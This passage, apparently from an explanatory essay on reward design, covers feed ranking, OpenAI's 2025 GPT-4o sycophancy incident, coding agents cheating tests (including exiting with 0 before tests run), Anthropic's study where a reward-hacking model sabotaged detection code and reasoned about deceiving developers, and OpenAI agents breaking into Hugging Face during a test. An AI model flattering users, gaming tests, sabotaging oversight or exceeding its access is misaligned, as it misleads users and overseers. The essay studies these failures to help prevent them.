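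When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and was no more one-sided than Twitter's. They had few posts to choose from, and Twitter's formula had picked about half of them, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. A platform with millions of posts might do better.

A more general objection comes from economists, who often trust what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. For example, someone can sincerely ask for long articles about housing policy but never open one. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict and train on.

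The bias in people's answers seems to depend on the subject. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may be ashamed of favouring their own race but see nothing wrong with favouring their own party. Epstein, whose team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, warns that it too could just reflect personal tastes.

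Platforms can combine engagement data with users' survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still has the most influence on ranking. I would treat neither engagement nor survey answers as the goal. When people keep clicking on something they say they don't want, the disagreement is a reason to investigate.

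### Correcting the feeds

Facebook had met the problem before X did. In 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "deeper" engagement, such as comments and reactions, to bring people closer together. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about political opponents were particularly good at drawing comments and "angry" reactions. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from leaked company documents, that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero, but an angry comment could still raise a post's score.

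X has tried to favour friendly replies instead. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote that the company had known that angry replies were bringing people more posts like the ones that provoked them. He answered Epstein's study by saying that X had since given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. According to JOPR's reading of the code, the change is smaller. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for their original posts, which raises it fourfold, to 20.

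In the earlier example, the friend's photo would now score 0.1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.30 and rank above the insult. The insult's score stays the same, so a reader whose friends seldom post may notice little difference. Bier says the change greatly reduced this kind of content, but Engadget's writer doubts this, based on his own feed. Repeating the 715-person study would be a better test than either impression.

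Platforms may fear that such corrections will drive users away, since most platforms earn money from advertising. Milli and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that the updated model agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

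OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

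Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives them 5 and 9. If approval has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 to 6 + 2.7 = 8.7. Now suppose another team adds a second signal with the same scores and the same weight of 0.3. If it were the only addition, the honest answer would still win. With both signals in place, the flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11, because the primary signal's share of the total has fallen even though its weight hasn't changed.

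Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It trusted their reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could not have resolved those doubts, because it measured approval, and too much weight on approval was part of the fault.

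OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or stop speaking to a relative need a candid answer, but they may not find out whether the advice was good until months after they have rated the reply. OpenAI also admitted that it had not made such personal advice a primary focus, even though more people were asking for it.

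OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release as a quick fix, then restored the earlier version of the model over the next two days. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. It also planned to run trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback, and to publish fuller release notes. These changes mostly affect how OpenAI checks a model. About the reward itself, it said only that it would refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

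Later work suggests that user approval will remain a misleading reward. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so rewarding their approval would have reinforced the sycophancy.

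### Coding agents that cheat on tests

METR's studies of merged code showed that software can legitimately pass its tests and still be unfit to use. An agent may also pass the tests without doing the work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many cases of reward hacking to two oversights. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, as when a racing agent circles the same checkpoints forever to collect points, or fail to foresee an action that earns a high score, such as exploiting a bug.

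Coding tests offer many opportunities of the second kind. A program that finishes normally returns the number 0 to the computer, and testing software may treat that as success. An agent can then add an instruction that ends the program with a 0 before any test runs, and receive a full point for code that does nothing the user asked for.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns from being rewarded for this. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting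 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also reasoned about deceiving its developers and cooperated with imaginary criminals.

Nobody had rewarded sabotage. The researchers think the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating strengthened the rest. After ordinary safety training on chat-like questions, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

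One remedy was to stop the cheating, for example by penalising it. Another was to add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because cheating no longer meant breaking a rule. This protects against the wider damage, but users still get code that doesn't work.

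The experiment shows that such a spread is possible in realistic training, but not how common it is. The researchers taught the model the tricks beforehand and chose tasks where those tricks would work. They also noted that they could easily detect its misbehaviour with ordinary tests, which might not be true of a more capable model.

Cheating also makes it harder to know what a system can do. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on how cheating is scored. A developer who chose models by the more generous score could end up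 with the one that cheats most successfully. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Closing one loophole leaves others open, so a developer can run the final tests where the agent can't change them, keep some tests hidden from it, and have people read a sample of the code that passed. If the share of passing code that works for users falls while the test score rises, the reward no longer measures how well the agent does the work.

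### What to do after release

Google PAIR suggests that teams prepare for such failures by imagining that the system has optimised the reward perfectly, and by picturing the user's 1,000th day with the product. For example, a feed that perfectly maximised replies would be full of arguments, and a chatbot that perfectly maximised thumbs-up ratings would never tell users they were wrong. Teams can work out these answers in a minute, without any data.

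Considering the 1,000th day of use reveals harms that build up slowly. PAIR's example is an app that rewards sharing and sends so many notifications that it becomes a nuisance. By then people have also adapted to the system. Users of X, for instance, may have learned to write posts that draw replies, so even a feed in date order would contain more of those posts.

No team will foresee everything, so PAIR also asks teams to agree in advance on what they will do if a measure gets worse. Its template is "If [measure] for [feature] drops below or goes above [threshold], we will [action]." In one example, a running app's team will check its model if users reject more than 20% of the suggested playlists and routes. In another, people open the app often, which would look like success on an engagement measure alone, but they complete only 25% of their runs, so the team will talk to them and perhaps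 send fewer notifications.

Google PAIR's worksheet then has the team ask whether the measure means something for every user, how it might harm some of them, and whether it will still describe success on day 1,000. It ends with spaces for a review date and the names of attendees. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand matters because a team under pressure to launch can find a reason to discount a bad result, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts. PAIR also suggests following social media for signs of harm to people the team's measures leave out.

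The team should write down its weights and the reason for each. X keeps its weights separate from the main code because they change often, and a comment in the code now explains why the penalty for a report is so large. Without that comment, a new engineer might make the same mistake as the people who counted 468 likes. The record should also show each signal's share of the total reward, so that the team notices when several small additions have weakened the most important signal.

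### A filled-in example

Suppose the clinic now uses Model B from the earlier comparison. A nurse rereads 100 randomly chosen messages from the queue every working day, or about 2,000 a month. The clinic's record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | One miss counts as much as 50 false alarms. |
| Reason | The doctor would open up to 51 messages to find one that is urgent. Below a ratio of about 33, Model A would do less harm. |
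| If the system optimised the reward perfectly | The doctor would see every urgent message and no routine ones. Patients in the queue would still not know whether anyone had read their message, so we will send them an acknowledgement. |
| The 1,000th day | Patients may have learned which words bring a quick answer. The doctor may have started to skim flagged messages, because most are routine. |
| Rule | If the monthly check finds seven or more urgent messages in the queue, we will lower the threshold for alerting the doctor from 2% to 1% that day and look for the cause. |
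| Reviews | First Tuesday of January, April, July and October, with the nurse, the doctor, an engineer, the clinic's manager and two patients. |
| Changes | Date, old and new weights, who asked for the change, and why. |

The threshold of seven is based on Model B's miss rate. The model missed 1 urgent message among the 851 it queued, so a sample of 2,000 should contain two or three. If that rate stayed the same, chance would produce seven or more in about one month in 100. If the rate quadrupled, the count would reach seven in about five months out of six, but if it only doubled, the count would do so in about one month out of five. A threshold of five would detect smaller increases but raise more false alarms, so the team is weighing the same two kinds of error as the system it is checking. A single serious injury should prompt a review whatever the count.

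When the rule is triggered, the team should find out what has changed before changing the weights. Patients may be describing an illness that is missing from the training data, in which case the model needs new data. A software update may have stopped the model from reading patients' records. If the model is working as before and the doctor now thinks a miss is worse than she first said, the team should change the 50, rank some real cases again to test the new figure, and enter her reason in the record.
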